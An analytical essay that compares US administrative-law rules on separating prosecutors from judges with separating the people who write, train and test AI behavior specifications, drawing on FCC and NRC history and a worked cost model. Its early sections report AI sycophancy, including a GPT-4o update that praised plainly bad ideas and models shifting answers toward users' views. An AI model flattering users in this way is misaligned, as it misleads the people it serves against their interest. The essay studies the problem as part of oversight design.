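# What it costs to separate the people who write an AI model's behavior rules, train the model and check its compliance

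## The three jobs and the legal rule they are compared with

Developers partly determine how AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude behave, by choosing a behavior and training the assistant toward it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each publish a behavior specification, a written statement of how an AI model should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Some people at a developer write the specification, some train the model to follow it, and some test whether the trained model complies.

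The question of whether different people should do these jobs, and how freely they may talk to each other, closely resembles one in US administrative law. Agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, bring cases against companies and also decide them. Since 1946, a federal statute has barred an agency's investigators and prosecutors from privately advising the officials who decide their cases. Critics say such separation deprives officials of expertise and slows decisions, because the excluded staff often know the most about the case. Defenders answer that people who have taken a side cannot give neutral advice.

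### One rule through three jobs

One behavior rule might be that an assistant should not flatter its users. AI researchers use the term sycophancy for when a model agrees with whatever the user seems to believe, or praises work that does not deserve it.

Specification writing means stating the rule and deciding how it applies in hard cases. In the February 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI described the assistant it wanted as "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise" (quoted in The Decoder, a technology news site). That description doesn't settle every case, because the same document asks the assistant to be warm, and warmth sometimes favors a kind lie. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the assistant should be polite but should not tell white lies that amount to sycophancy and work against the user's interest. Writers must also decide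 who may change a rule. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains root-level rules, which nobody outside the company can override, and defaults, which users or developers can. For instance, if a user asks for a roast, the assistant should generally deliver one despite a default against abuse.

Training is the job of producing a model that behaves this way. A developer first trains a model to predict text, then shapes its behavior as an assistant in post-training. In one common method, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the developer adjusts the assistant to give more answers that score well. This process can reward flattery unintentionally. *I Trust LLMs More When They Tell Me I'm Wrong* (Willems, 2026) summarizes an Anthropic study of five assistants in which the models shifted their answers toward a user's stated views. Human raters were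 also more likely to prefer answers that matched those views, and they sometimes chose a convincing flattering answer over a correct one. Willems adds that training on human preferences contributes to sycophancy but does not fully explain it.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after training had moved the model away from one of the company's rules and ChatGPT had begun praising plainly bad ideas. According to *Sycophant LLMs and the Case for Specialized Intelligence*, a blog post by the AI vendor webAI, OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened another signal that had kept sycophancy in check. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, uses the update as an example of the gap between the written rules and the model's conduct.

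Training dynamics are the ways a model's behavior changes during training, including effects nobody intended. Generalization is how a model applies what it learned in training to situations that training did not include. OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behavior that contradicts the Model Spec, and that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then act differently in a new setting.

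Compliance evaluation is the job of testing whether the model behaves as its specification says. OpenAI has released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many statements in its Model Spec as possible with a small number of examples, and it runs separate tests for sycophancy. A simple sycophancy test asks the model the same question twice, once with the user's opinion attached, and counts how often the answer changes. This is measurement, but other parts of the job require interpretation, such as deciding whether generous comments on a beginner's poem count as warmth or as a violation of the specification.

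When a test shows that a model doesn't follow its rules, the developer can change either the model or the rules. OpenAI says it treats such gaps as serious bugs and works to adjust either the behavior or the Model Spec until the two agree. Changing the rule is often sensible, since a test may show that it was badly drafted. But because the developer can change either one, it matters who runs the test. Someone who wrote the rule may conclude that it never really forbade what the model does, and someone who trained the model has an interest in its passing.

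### Who may not advise whom

Congress addressed a similar worry about federal agencies in the Administrative Procedure Act, which President Truman signed on June 11, 1946. Section 554(d) requires separation of functions, meaning that people who investigate or prosecute a case may not also decide it or privately advise those who do. In *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980), the court described the provision as an effort to minimize the unfairness of putting prosecution and judgment in one agency. The Department of Justice's 1947 manual remains the principal guide to the statute, according to *Administrative Procedure Act*, a page in the sourcebook of the Administrative Conference of the United States.

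Suppose the FTC accuses a company of deceptive advertising. A staff attorney investigates and argues the case. An administrative law judge (formerly called a hearing examiner) hears the evidence and writes the first decision, which the commissioners may then review. Under *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, the part of the US Code that contains the Act, the attorney may take part in the decision only "as witness or counsel in public proceedings", and so may not privately advise the judge or, later, the commissioners. The judge may not consult anyone on a disputed fact unless all parties have notice and a chance to participate, and may not be supervised by anyone who investigates or prosecutes for the agency.

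The Department of Justice's *Section 5—Adjudications* (1947), the chapter of the manual on this provision (then numbered 5(c)), explains that a judge may still discuss the record with agency staff who had no investigating or prosecuting role in the case. The department expected this to make decisions more accurate. It said these staff, including experts, could help the judge analyze the record but could not privately supply new facts.

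The bar also applies to particular cases rather than to job titles. An investigator may not advise on the decision "in that or a factually related case", and the Department of Justice took those words literally. Two cases are factually related when one party faces two proceedings that arise from the same or connected facts, such as an order to stop a practice and a separate action to revoke the party's license. An attorney who prosecuted one company may still advise on the case of another company whose conduct merely looks similar. A 1945 version of the bill would have excluded investigators and prosecutors from every decision in the agency. Congress chose the narrower wording, so staff can use expertise gained in one case to advise on a factually unrelated one.

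Congress then exempted several kinds of decision altogether:

- **Agency heads.** The wall does not apply to "the agency or a member or members of the body comprising the agency". A commissioner who directed an investigation may still vote on the outcome, because agency heads are by design responsible for both. The exemption is personal. In the Justice Department's reading, the staff who prosecuted the case still may not privately advise the commissioner.
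- **Initial licenses.** Congress reasoned that a first application for a license is much like rulemaking, since it turns on future policy more than on past misconduct. Renewals and revocations stay behind the wall because they often involve a review of what the license holder did.
- **Utilities and carriers.** Proceedings on the validity or application of their rates, facilities or practices are exempt too, as agencies often combine these questions with setting future rates.

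*Separation of Functions in Formal Licensing Adjudications* (Shulman, 1981) cites a Senate report in which the Judiciary Committee told agencies not to use the license exemption in cases that are accusatory and involve sharply contested facts.

Section 554(d) covers only formal adjudication, in which another statute requires the agency to decide on the record after an opportunity for a hearing. *The Rediscovered Stages of Agency Adjudication*, a law review article, describes how agencies resolve the vast majority of matters before that stage, through inspections, conferences and settlements.

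Separation of functions does not apply to rulemaking at all. The manual's opening chapter, *Fundamental Concepts*, explains that adjudication settles past or present rights and liabilities, and often involves accusations and disputes about who is telling the truth. Rulemaking sets policy for the future, and agency heads rely heavily on expert staff whom they hired to help with that. Even when a statute requires a formal hearing on a proposed rule, the hearing officer may consult anyone on the agency's staff. According to *Agency Separation of Functions*, a committee's explanation of a later reform bill, the bill would have extended separation of functions to rulemaking and initial licensing, but the current Act contains no such extension.

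### Three degrees of separation

"Separation" can refer to quite different arrangements, and much of the disagreement about cost depends on which one people have in mind.

An information wall is a ban on private communication between two groups inside one organization. The bar on advice from prosecutors is one example. At an AI developer, an information wall might prohibit evaluators from discussing a model with the people who trained it, or from seeing the training data. The drawback is the loss of knowledge held by the people closest to the case.

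A reporting line is the chain of managers to whom a team answers. Developers can separate reporting lines by having evaluators answer to an executive who has no responsibility for training, while everyone continues to read the same documents and attend the same meetings. Section 554(d) requires something similar for judges, and the Department of Justice advised agencies to put them in a unit of their own. The Department also gave a reason to think that this kind of separation can preserve access to expertise. A general counsel who supervises prosecutions is most likely to get involved in the hard and novel cases, and his involvement disqualifies him from advising the agency on them. If someone else supervises the prosecutions, the agency can consult its general counsel whenever it needs to.

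The strictest form of separation gives the job of judging to a separate organization with its own staff and budget. The US Tax Court, which decides disputes between taxpayers and the Internal Revenue Service, is an example. A minority of the committee whose 1941 report shaped the Act wanted this model for agencies generally, but the majority rejected it, largely because of cost and duplicated effort. The AI equivalent is an outside evaluator that tests models it did not build.

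An organization can keep two jobs separate at the lower levels while having both groups report to the same supervisor. *Separation of Functions at the FERC* describes how the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates gas and electricity, reorganized its lawyers in 1984. Until then, one office tried cases and another drafted the commission's opinions. The reorganization put both groups under the same associate general counsels, but different lawyers still did the two kinds of work, and the information wall between them remained. According to the article, a shared supervisor might learn in settlement talks what opinion writers should not know, and no outsider could tell whether the supervisor passed it on. Courts had given no clear answer on whether such a supervisor may advise on the decision. In 1958 a federal appeals court disqualified the Post Office's general counsel from deciding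 an appeal because he supervised the attorney who had prosecuted it, but later courts looked for actual involvement in the case.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Specification writing closely resembles rulemaking. The Model Spec sets general rules for future behavior and consists largely of policy choices, such as how much warmth to trade for candor. OpenAI compares the document to a written constitution with case law around it. If the comparison with rulemaking holds, the legal model gives little support to separating specification writers from trainers. Rulemakers may consult whoever knows the subject, and trainers are the expert staff on how a rule will affect a model. The law does not prohibit separating the two groups, but a developer that wanted to do so would need some other argument for it.

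Compliance evaluation resembles adjudication because an evaluator applies an existing rule to past conduct. But Section 554 does not cover "proceedings in which decisions rest solely on inspections, tests, or elections". The 1941 committee's examples included grading grain and inspecting ships and locomotives. It thought that a skilled inspector's own test was the surest way to get the right answer, and that a formal hearing would add no protection. Counting how often a model caves to a user's opinion is a lot like grading grain, while deciding whether kind words about a poem break the rule is more like judging. The case for separation is therefore stronger for the interpretive half of the evaluator's work than for the counting half. The exception doesn't suggest that makers should test their own products, since the Coast Guard inspector in the committee's example inspects ships that someone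 else owns.

The license exemption also has a rough parallel, since deciding whether to release a new model is something like granting an initial license, while deciding whether a released model broke its specification is more like revoking one. On that reading, the separation the law requires would matter most after an incident. The Senate committee's warning would still apply to a release decision if staff disagreed sharply about whether the model had failed a test.

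Training does not fit the Act's categories, because trainers neither state a rule nor settle a case. They carry out a policy, which lawyers would call executive work. *The Rediscovered Stages of Agency Adjudication* argues that the Act has no category for executive work because its framers thought of agencies as acting only like legislatures or courts. Trainers know the case from the inside, as prosecutors do, but a prosecutor wants a finding of guilt, and section 554(d) protects the accused from that zeal. A trainer would generally like the model to pass, so the danger is leniency. A trainer who privately briefs an evaluator is closer to a company that privately lobbies the judge in its case. Lawyers call this an ex parte contact, a private communication about a case with the person deciding it, made without the other parties. Shulman notes that the term usually describes contacts from outside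 an agency, while separation of functions deals with its internal staff.

The biggest difference is in who stands accused. A company facing the FTC has property and liberty at stake and a right to a fair hearing, and that right is much of the reason the law accepts the drawbacks of separation. A model has no such right. Users and the public still have an interest in accurate verdicts, but separation serves that interest only if it makes verdicts more accurate. Evaluators can also rerun a test on the same model a thousand times, which no judge can do with a witness, so other people can check their work without relying on their neutrality alone.

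Even a developer that copied the rule faithfully would separate the jobs only narrowly. The trainer of one model could not privately advise on the verdict about that model, or about another proceeding arising from the same facts. The trainer could still advise on a different team's model and help write the next edition of the specification.

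## The argument in theory: knowledge and speed against impartiality

The dispute over separating judges from prosecutors is older than the Administrative Procedure Act. In 1934, a committee of the American Bar Association proposed that federal agencies give up their judicial work, preferably to a new administrative court. Two years later it named three evils that the court would cure: agencies acted as both prosecutor and judge, the officials who judged cases had insecure jobs, and nobody independent had effective control over their decisions. O'Reilly (1937), in *The Federal Administrative Court Proposal*, objected that the committee had not shown how serious these evils were, so nobody could tell whether the court was a good remedy. He put the burden of proof on the reformers, partly because such a large reorganization would be very hard to undo. The committee withdrew the proposal in 1937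 but kept most of the principles behind it.

### The split of 1941

In 1940 President Roosevelt vetoed a bill to overhaul agency procedure, because he expected a report from a committee that the Attorney General had set up the year before. Walter Gellhorn, a law professor, directed the committee's study of 27 agencies. When the committee reported in January 1941, its members agreed on a broad range of reforms but divided sharply over separation of functions.

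The minority, McFarland, Stason and Vanderbilt, wanted one agency to make rules and a different agency to decide cases. The majority objected to the cost and duplicated effort, and thought an information wall inside a single agency would be enough to ensure fairness.

Both groups accepted that investigators should not privately advise judges, and the report gave two reasons. An investigator is likely to bring in facts he found on his own, which no witness has sworn to and the other side has had no chance to rebut. The report also held that "a man who has buried himself on one side of an issue" can no longer judge it dispassionately.

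Disclosure solves the problem of secret facts, because the investigator can put them on the record for everyone to answer. It doesn't remove an investigator's commitment to one side, so the committee wanted advocates to argue in public and other people to decide. The same distinction matters at an AI developer. A trainer might tell an evaluator that a model failed a test only because the test prompt was garbled, and the evaluator can check that. But if the trainer says the failure is too minor to count, he is making a judgment in which he has a stake.

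The majority also wanted to protect the people who heard cases, whom it called hearing commissioners. An agency would nominate them, but a new outside office would appoint them for seven years and could remove them only after a hearing on formal charges. The agency would still pay their salaries. Horack, in *Administrative Procedure*, a 1941 review of the report, wrote that such officials would "serve two masters" and feel inconsistent pressures. He also saw a risk that independent commissioners might delay and harass the agency's work. He had noticed friction between the tax and customs bureaus and the separate tribunals that reviewed them, though he allowed that these might be isolated cases. He thought the majority's long argument for semi-independent judges was expedient rather than sincere, but that only a trial could show whether the idea worked.

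### What impartiality trades away

Congress adopted internal separation in 1946, and critics then turned to its drawbacks. Agencies exist to concentrate expertise, and Shulman observed in 1981 that their decisions increasingly depended on scientific and economic data, which the staff most involved in a case could explain best. In December 1980, a committee of the Administrative Conference, a federal body that recommends procedural reforms, urged agencies with strict separation rules to loosen them. After a long debate, the Conference sent the proposal back for revision.

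But useful knowledge is not enough to justify private advice. Shulman points out that companies and other outside parties also know things that would help a judge. In 1976 Congress still barred them from privately contacting the officials who decide formal cases, because it thought such contact was unfair.

Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, makes the most general version of the critics' case. The title refers to the maxim that no one should be judge in his own case, which the US Supreme Court has called a mainstay of the American system of government. Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, calls the maxim a "misleading half-truth". He argues that impartiality is one good among several and that lawmakers routinely give up some of it to get more of the others.

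Separating the roles takes money and time. Local tennis tournaments often provide referees only for the last rounds because refereeing every match would cost too much. In earlier rounds, players call the balls on their own side. Federal judges rule on motions to disqualify themselves, partly because calling in a second judge causes delay. An AI developer would face similar delays if a second team had to review every reported fault before anyone could repair it.

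Requiring impartiality can also exclude people with knowledge. Courts today exclude jurors who already know about a case, whereas medieval English courts chose jurors from the locality. Vermeule considers this tension chronic because the people with a stake in a decision have the most reason to learn about it. Courts often favor knowledge. In *Liteky v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a judge who comes to think badly of a defendant while hearing the evidence is not disqualified for that reason. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), it let a state medical board investigate a doctor and then rule on his license. The Court said that a ban on combining the two jobs would invalidate too many procedures that worked well.

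Vermeule's third cost is the loss of what he calls institutional energy. People who care about an outcome act more readily than neutral people do, and sometimes what they want is also what the public needs. Alexander Hamilton defended the president's power to pardon traitors on similar grounds, despite the risk that a president would protect his friends. He argued that a well-timed pardon might end a rebellion, and that losing even an hour waiting for Congress might be fatal. Trainers probably have some of this energy, because a fault in their own model embarrasses them and they don't need to persuade another team to care about it. But embarrassment can also make them slow to admit the fault.

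Lawmakers also accept self-judging to protect an institution's independence. Congress sets its own pay because the framers feared that the states would control its members by paying them. "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid," Hamilton said. A developer might similarly object that an outside body with a veto over its releases could use the veto to get its way on other matters. But Hamilton's remark also counts against the developer, which pays its own evaluators much as the agencies would have paid the hearing commissioners.

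An outside judge may be biased too. James Landis, who defended the New Deal agencies in 1938, argued that if courts took over the agencies' cases, judges would impose the opinions of an earlier era. An evaluator from outside the training team may likewise have strong opinions about which faults matter, and these may not match the specification.

Vermeule advises designers to consider the precautions they already have before adding another, and to stop when the next one's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits. He concedes that finding this point usually takes informed guesswork, and he does not conclude that separation is usually a mistake. On this approach, separating trainers from evaluators is less useful at a developer whose models outsiders can test thoroughly, and more useful for decisions made before outsiders have any access.

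### Are the costs as large as critics say?

Vermeule shows that the drawbacks of impartiality can outweigh its benefits, but he does not measure either. *Against Administrative Judges* (Barnett 2016) gives some figures comparing two groups of federal officials who do much the same job. Administrative law judges have considerable protection. An outside agency oversees their hiring, their own agency cannot freely discipline or remove them, and the 1946 Act limits their private contacts. There are probably about twice as many administrative judges, who generally have no such protection, and no statute stops agency officials from privately discussing a pending case with them.

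Agencies prefer administrative judges because they seem cheaper, quicker and more expert. Barnett quotes one supporter of this view, the law professor Michael Asimow, who wrote in 2004 that formal hearings interfere with an agency's management of its cases and raise its costs. Barnett thinks agencies exaggerate these advantages. About half of administrative judges earn nearly as much as administrative law judges, or more. Even if the pay gap for the rest were as large as possible, an agency would almost always save less than $3 million. Many supposedly informal hearings are already fairly formal. Many cases need no technical expertise, and for those that do, the government could let agencies consider expertise when they hire protected judges.

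Barnett's salary figures are decent evidence that protecting a judge's job costs little. They are much weaker evidence of what a judge loses when the best-informed staff may not advise her, because salaries don't measure that loss. The figures therefore support separate reporting lines better than they support information walls.

Barnett also argues that weak independence causes distrust. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, won every case it brought before its own judges in 2012, but fewer than 75% of similar cases in court. Barnett acknowledges that the agency may have kept its easier cases in house. Defendants sued anyway, and in 2015 some courts halted the agency's proceedings over a constitutional question about how it appointed its judges. When the SEC invited one judge to declare whether he had felt pressure to rule for the agency, he declined.

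The SEC's judges were administrative law judges and already had the Act's protections, but this internal separation did not reassure the companies that appeared before them. An AI developer that separates its staff to earn trust may find that outsiders discount a favorable verdict from them, however careful the separation.

*The False Allure of the Anti-Accumulation Principle* (Herz and Stack, 2022), a law review article, rejects the idea that the US Constitution forbids one agency from making rules, enforcing them and judging violations. Supporters of that idea often quote James Madison, who wrote that the accumulation of all powers in the same hands was "the very definition of tyranny". Herz and Stack reply that Madison was defending a constitution that blended powers, and objected only when one branch held the whole power of another. They also argue that fairness, the danger of faction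 and efficiency do not justify a general ban on combining these functions within the executive branch, where agencies already face many outside checks. In their view, the legitimate complaints are mostly about due process, such as a person's right to know the law and get a fair hearing.

If they are right, nobody can settle the question for AI developers by declaring that whoever writes a rule must never judge compliance with it. Since a model has no right to a hearing, the due process complaint does not apply. The remaining argument for separation is that it produces better information.

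### Why two opposed investigators may find more than one neutral investigator

The committee of 1941 saw an advocate's commitment as a danger to the decision, but *Advocates* (1999), by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, presents it as a way to motivate people to look for evidence.

Suppose a manager at an AI developer must decide whether to make an assistant less warm, make it warmer, or leave it alone. There may be evidence that the assistant flatters people, that it is too curt, or both. If staff find only one kind of evidence, the manager changes the assistant accordingly. If they find both or neither, the manager leaves it alone. The manager cannot observe how much effort staff put into finding evidence, so can reward them only according to the resulting decision.

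In the first case, one neutral investigator has to look for evidence of both flattery and curtness. The assistant stays as it is when nobody looks, so a bonus for leaving it unchanged would reward idleness. The bonus must therefore depend on a change. But once the investigator has found evidence of flattery, evidence of curtness would cancel it out and he would lose the bonus. He therefore has a reason to stop looking or, if he has already found both, to hide one.

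Some invented numbers show how expensive this is. Let each search succeed 40% of the time and cost the investigator 1 unit of effort:

- **One investigator, one search.** The manager makes a change 40% of the time.
- **One investigator, both searches.** The manager makes a change when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 48% of the time. The extra search raises the chance of a bonus by only 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 12.5 units to make it worthwhile. On average the manager pays 6 units for 2 units of work.
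- **Two opposed investigators.** One looks only for flattery and earns a bonus if the manager makes the assistant less warm. The other looks only for curtness and earns a bonus if the manager makes it warmer. Each wins 24% of the time by searching and never wins otherwise. A bonus of about 4.2 units is enough, and on average the manager pays 2 units in total.

More generally, if a search succeeds with probability x and costs c, a single investigator needs a bonus of c/(x(1−2x)), while each of two opposed investigators needs c/(x(1−x)). When x reaches one half, no bonus can motivate a single investigator to do both searches, because the second search no longer raises the chance of a change.

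The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced this problem in a hearing on a water permit for the Seabrook nuclear power plant. According to Shulman, the agency told its staff not to argue for any particular result, which allowed them to advise its head on the decision afterward. Opponents of the plant complained that the staff had given up their role as zealous advocates for the public interest. The court rejected this as a legal argument, but it was a reasonable concern about incentives. Neutral staff keep their access to the decision maker but may have less reason to investigate thoroughly.

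The economic argument supports giving trainers and evaluators different goals and rewards, but not restricting what information they share. Both investigators can read the same files and attend the same meetings, because their motivation comes from their rewards and doesn't depend on keeping information from them. The argument also requires a neutral manager to weigh the evidence, so a developer that relied on it would still have to give the final decision to someone other than the trainers and evaluators.

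Opposed interests without a referee are less reliable. Vermeule notes that tennis players who call their own lines have a reason to be honest while the opponent can still retaliate, and that unfair calls multiply as the match nears its end. He also criticizes Madison's hope that ambition would counteract ambition in government, because Madison never explained why officials would put their institution's interests ahead of their own or their party's. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, pay provides that motive. Their result therefore depends on the organization setting the rewards correctly and being unable to reward anything except decisions. A developer could reward the search directly by hiding known faults in a model and counting how many a team finds, which would remove much of the advantage of having two opposed teams.

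### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how knowledge, speed and impartiality trade off. Suppose a fault in a deployed AI model causes 1 unit of harm a day. If a team misses the fault, or spots it and ignores it, the fault lasts 90 days. Otherwise it lasts until the team repairs it. The expected harm per fault is the share of faults repaired times the repair time in days, plus the share not repaired times 90.

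| Team that checks the model | Spots | Ignores, of those spotted | Days to repair | Repairs, of all faults | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined with training | 90% | 30% | 5 | 63% | 36.5 |
| Separate, without access to training information | 60% | 5% | 15 | 57% | 47.3 |
| Separate, with access to training information | 85% | 5% | 15 | 81% | 29.4 |

The combined team knows the model best and works fastest, but it persuades itself not to act on many of the faults it finds. The 63% of faults it repairs contribute about 3.2 units of harm, and the 37% it leaves unrepaired contribute 33.3.

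The separate team without access does worst, although it is nearly impartial. Even if it ignored none of the faults it spotted, it would repair only 60% of all faults, and the expected harm would be 45 units. The combined team would have to ignore about 44% of the faults it spots, rather than 30%, before the team without access did better.

The separate team with access does best because it loses little knowledge and ignores few faults. It takes three times as long as the combined team to make a repair, but that adds 10 days to a fault, while an unrepaired fault lasts 90. This advantage depends heavily on the 90-day figure. If unrepaired faults last L days, expected harm is 3.15 + 0.37L for the combined team and 12.11 + 0.1925L for the separate team with access. The two are equal when L is about 50. When L is 30, expected harm is 14.3 for the combined team and 17.9 for the separate team with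 access. So the combined team does better when something else, such as complaints from users, would end most faults within about 50 days. The combined team does better than the separate team without access however long faults last, because it repairs more of them and does so sooner.

Other assumptions matter as well. Holding everything else fixed, with L back at 90 days, the separate team with access loses its lead over the combined team if any one of these is true:

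- The combined team ignores fewer than about 21% of the faults it spots.
- The separate team spots fewer than about 75% of faults.
- The separate team takes more than about 24 days to make a repair.

The assumption about ignored faults is probably the hardest to check, since a team that ignores a fault may leave no record of having seen it. It is also the assumption that critics and defenders of separation disagree about most. Critics tend to expect professionals who know a system well to be honest about it, while the 1941 committee doubted that people could judge fairly after taking a side.

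The calculation also treats every fault as equally harmful. If the combined team ignores mostly trivial faults, its 30% overstates the harm. If it ignores the faults that would be most embarrassing or expensive to admit, and those are also the most harmful, the harm is greater than the table shows. The calculation also leaves out false alarms: a team that earns credit for finding faults may report behavior that the specification allows, and the developer may then waste time on a repair or make the model worse. Finally, the table omits the cost of employing a second team, which was one of the majority's main objections in 1941. A developer that finds few faults each year might reasonably decide that preventing 7 units of harm per fault does not justify the salaries.

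## Agencies that cut decision makers off from their staff

The worked example uses invented numbers, so it does not show how much officials really lose when the best-informed staff may not advise them. Some evidence comes from two US agencies, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which both had information walls far stricter than the 1946 Act requires. Critics of both agencies said the walls wasted expertise, and critics of the FCC said they also caused delay.

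### The review staff that could not recommend

The FCC licenses radio and television stations and regulates interstate telephone and telegraph companies. When several companies wanted the same television channel, an examiner held a hearing and wrote an initial decision. The parties could file objections, and the seven commissioners then decided the case.

Applicants complained that they were not always treated fairly, and Congress tried to guarantee fair treatment in the *Communications Act Amendments, 1952*. The law told the Commission to set up a "review staff" of lawyers, engineers and accountants who belonged to no other part of the agency and worked only on cases that had gone to a hearing. They could summarize the evidence, compile the facts relevant to the parties' objections, and draft opinions and orders, but only "without recommendations" and under specific directions from the commissioners.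 No other employee could do this work, although each commissioner kept his own legal assistant and engineering assistant.

The law also widened the group of people who could not privately advise the commissioners:

| Who may privately advise the commissioners on a case? | 1946 Act | 1952 law |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who prosecuted that case | No | No |
| Staff who prosecuted only unrelated cases | Yes | No |
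| The General Counsel's and Chief Engineer's staff, if they had no part in the case | Yes | No |
| Staff who draft the decision | Yes | They may draft it but not recommend an outcome |
| Any staff, on a first application for a license | Yes | No, the same limits apply |

The 1952 law also extended the ban on private consultation from disputed facts to questions of law, so an examiner with a hard legal problem could not ask a colleague about it unless the two were hearing the same case.

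Suppose a company asked to join a pending case. At most agencies, a staff lawyer could give the commissioners a draft order with a note on why they should sign it. At the FCC, the review staff could describe the request but not recommend a decision. The commissioners had to decide and give instructions before the staff drafted an order.

In June 1961 the Commission told Congress that the ban on recommendations was "both wasteful and inefficient". Its statement is in the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Federal Communications Commission Reorganization* (1961), the record of hearings on a bill to change the agency's procedures. The Commission said the ban was wasteful because it lost much of the help that the review staff could have given, and inefficient because even the most routine rulings took two steps, instructions and then a draft. It added that no other federal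 regulatory agency put its opinion writers under such a rule. It also thought it pointless to cut itself off from its General Counsel, its chief legal officer.

The commissioners were asking for more freedom, so they had an interest in describing the wall between them and their staff as harmful. They also named no case that they had decided badly for lack of advice. But they wanted to return to the 1946 test and extend it to first applications for a license, rather than abolish separation of functions. The bill would have dropped an explicit ban on private approaches by people who had taken part in a case. The Commission asked Congress to keep that ban and extend it to outsiders who had taken no part. Because the commissioners wanted some of the rules to be stricter, their complaint about the rest is more believable.

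President Kennedy had already proposed reorganizing the agency. Both houses rejected his plan, mainly because it gave the chairman too much power, and then enacted most of the rest. Kennedy signed the new law, which gave the Commission most of what it had asked for, on August 31, 1961. According to the Federal Communications Commission's *27th annual report* (1961), the staff could now recommend decisions, commissioners could consult the General Counsel and the Chief Engineer, and examiners could consult each other on points of law. The law also prohibited off-the-record approaches in these cases.

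### How much of the delay came from the wall

The FCC was slow. James Landis, the defender of the New Deal agencies, reviewed the regulators for President-elect Kennedy. In *Report on Regulatory Agencies to the President-Elect*, Landis (1960) counted only 32 cases that the commissioners themselves had decided in fiscal 1959, all about broadcasting licenses. After the examiner's report, nine of these took another 6 to 12 months and ten took one to two years. The 1952 law had set a target of six months from the end of the hearing, so at least 19 of the 32 missed it. These delays came at the stage where the review staff worked, which fits the Commission's complaint.

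Five years after the law took effect, Fisher, a Washington lawyer, gave a fuller account of how the wall caused delay in a journal article also titled *Communications Act Amendments, 1952*. Fisher described two bottlenecks. The commissioners had to decide a great many matters personally with little help, and for every ruling, large or small, a member of the review staff had to learn the whole case, write a complete summary, wait for instructions, and then write the decision. In June 1957 the agency had 360 hearing cases pending. Some television cases had taken more than four years, and lawyers told clients whose applications were likely to need a hearing to expect at least two years.

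Fisher thought the flood of television applications would have strained any procedure, so he did not blame the separation rules for all of this. He considered another part of the 1952 law worse. It let a competitor protest a license that the Commission had granted without a hearing, and the protest often stopped the new station until a hearing was finished, which usually took more than a year. Existing stations used these protests to keep rivals off the air.

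Landis doubted that the commissioners were overworked. He thought the main problem was the quality of the commissioners, who put off major decisions and never settled on criteria for choosing among applicants. Fisher and Landis were partly counting different things, since Fisher's total included cases at every stage and Landis's 32 included only cases that the commissioners decided. But if Landis was right, better advice from the staff would have had a limited effect, because the commissioners had trouble making decisions.

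Agencies that didn't ban recommendations were also slow. Landis reported that formal cases closed in 1960 by the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, were about 32 months old on average. Contested cases at the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads, tended to take 18 to 36 months. He thought the main cause of delay across the agencies was the growing amount of business, but he also said the 1946 Act had slowed many matters by making agencies behave more like courts. The FCC's extra step must have taken some time, but these comparisons suggest it was a modest part of the total.

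A fall in delay after 1961 would also not show that the wall had slowed cases, because other changes in the new law could explain it. The law let the Commission hand cases to panels of commissioners or boards of employees, refuse petitions for review without giving reasons, and decide whether to hear oral argument. The Commission expected delegation to speed up hearings substantially.

The ban on recommendations also addressed a real problem, though clumsily, by forcing officials to reach their own conclusions. Landis reported a common complaint among lawyers that staffs had "captured" the commissions. He described one commissioner whose workload required a decision every five minutes of the working day. An official in that position will probably sign whatever the staff recommends, so the staff in effect makes the decision.

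The ban also affected the reasons the agency gave for its decisions. Landis complained that the FCC's anonymous opinion writers picked from a collection of standards whichever ones supported the commissioners' choice. Staff who must write an opinion for an outcome they were given, and may not suggest one themselves, can hardly do anything else. However, Landis made a milder version of this complaint about agencies without such a ban, whose members also left others to write their opinions.

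Nobody measured whether separating commissioners from their staff made decisions fairer, which was the question that mattered most to Congress. Fisher, whose profession had welcomed the 1952 law, saw no appreciable improvement. He thought the serious pressure on commissioners came from outside the agency, from members of Congress, the executive branch and the industry. While one television case was pending, a rumor spread that an airline's subsidiary would win, and three senators wrote to the Federal Communications Commission to question whether an airline should have a license. In a case about a Boston television channel, the Commission later found that two applicants had been responsible for private attempts to influence a former commissioner, and it concluded that the original grant was voidable.

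The 1952 law barred the General Counsel from privately advising on any case that had gone to a hearing. Its explicit ban on private approaches from outside covered only people who had taken part in the case, so it did not apply to a senator who merely wrote a letter. The Commission believed that court decisions already prohibited such approaches, but it wanted an explicit ban in the statute. Congress had therefore restricted staff, who mostly had no reason to favor either side, more strictly than outsiders who did.

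### The nuclear regulator after Three Mile Island

The NRC licenses nuclear power plants. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, investigators examined how the agency worked. Shulman recounts what they found about its ex parte rule, which restricted private communication with the people deciding a case. He was working for the agency's general counsel and had written the agency's 1980 study of these rules.

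No statute required the NRC to go as far as it did, since the 1946 Act exempts first applications for a license. But the NRC counted as a party to its own licensing cases, and it applied its ex parte rule to its own employees as well as to outsiders. Shulman found that this rule, as the agency interpreted it, blocked far more internal communication than its separate rule on separation of functions.

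The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported in 1979 that the NRC's commissioners "have adopted unnecessarily stringent ex parte rules to preserve their adjudicative impartiality", but it made no recommendation about the rules. Its chief counsel went further and partly blamed the rules for a "strained communication system" that interfered with the agency's ability to protect public health and safety.

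A separate inquiry, the Rogovin Report, concluded in 1980 that the rule isolated the commissioners from detailed consideration of safety issues in particular cases and from "those within their own agency who have the most knowledge and expertise" on these issues. The report called for the agency to limit the rule sharply and apply it "more rationally".

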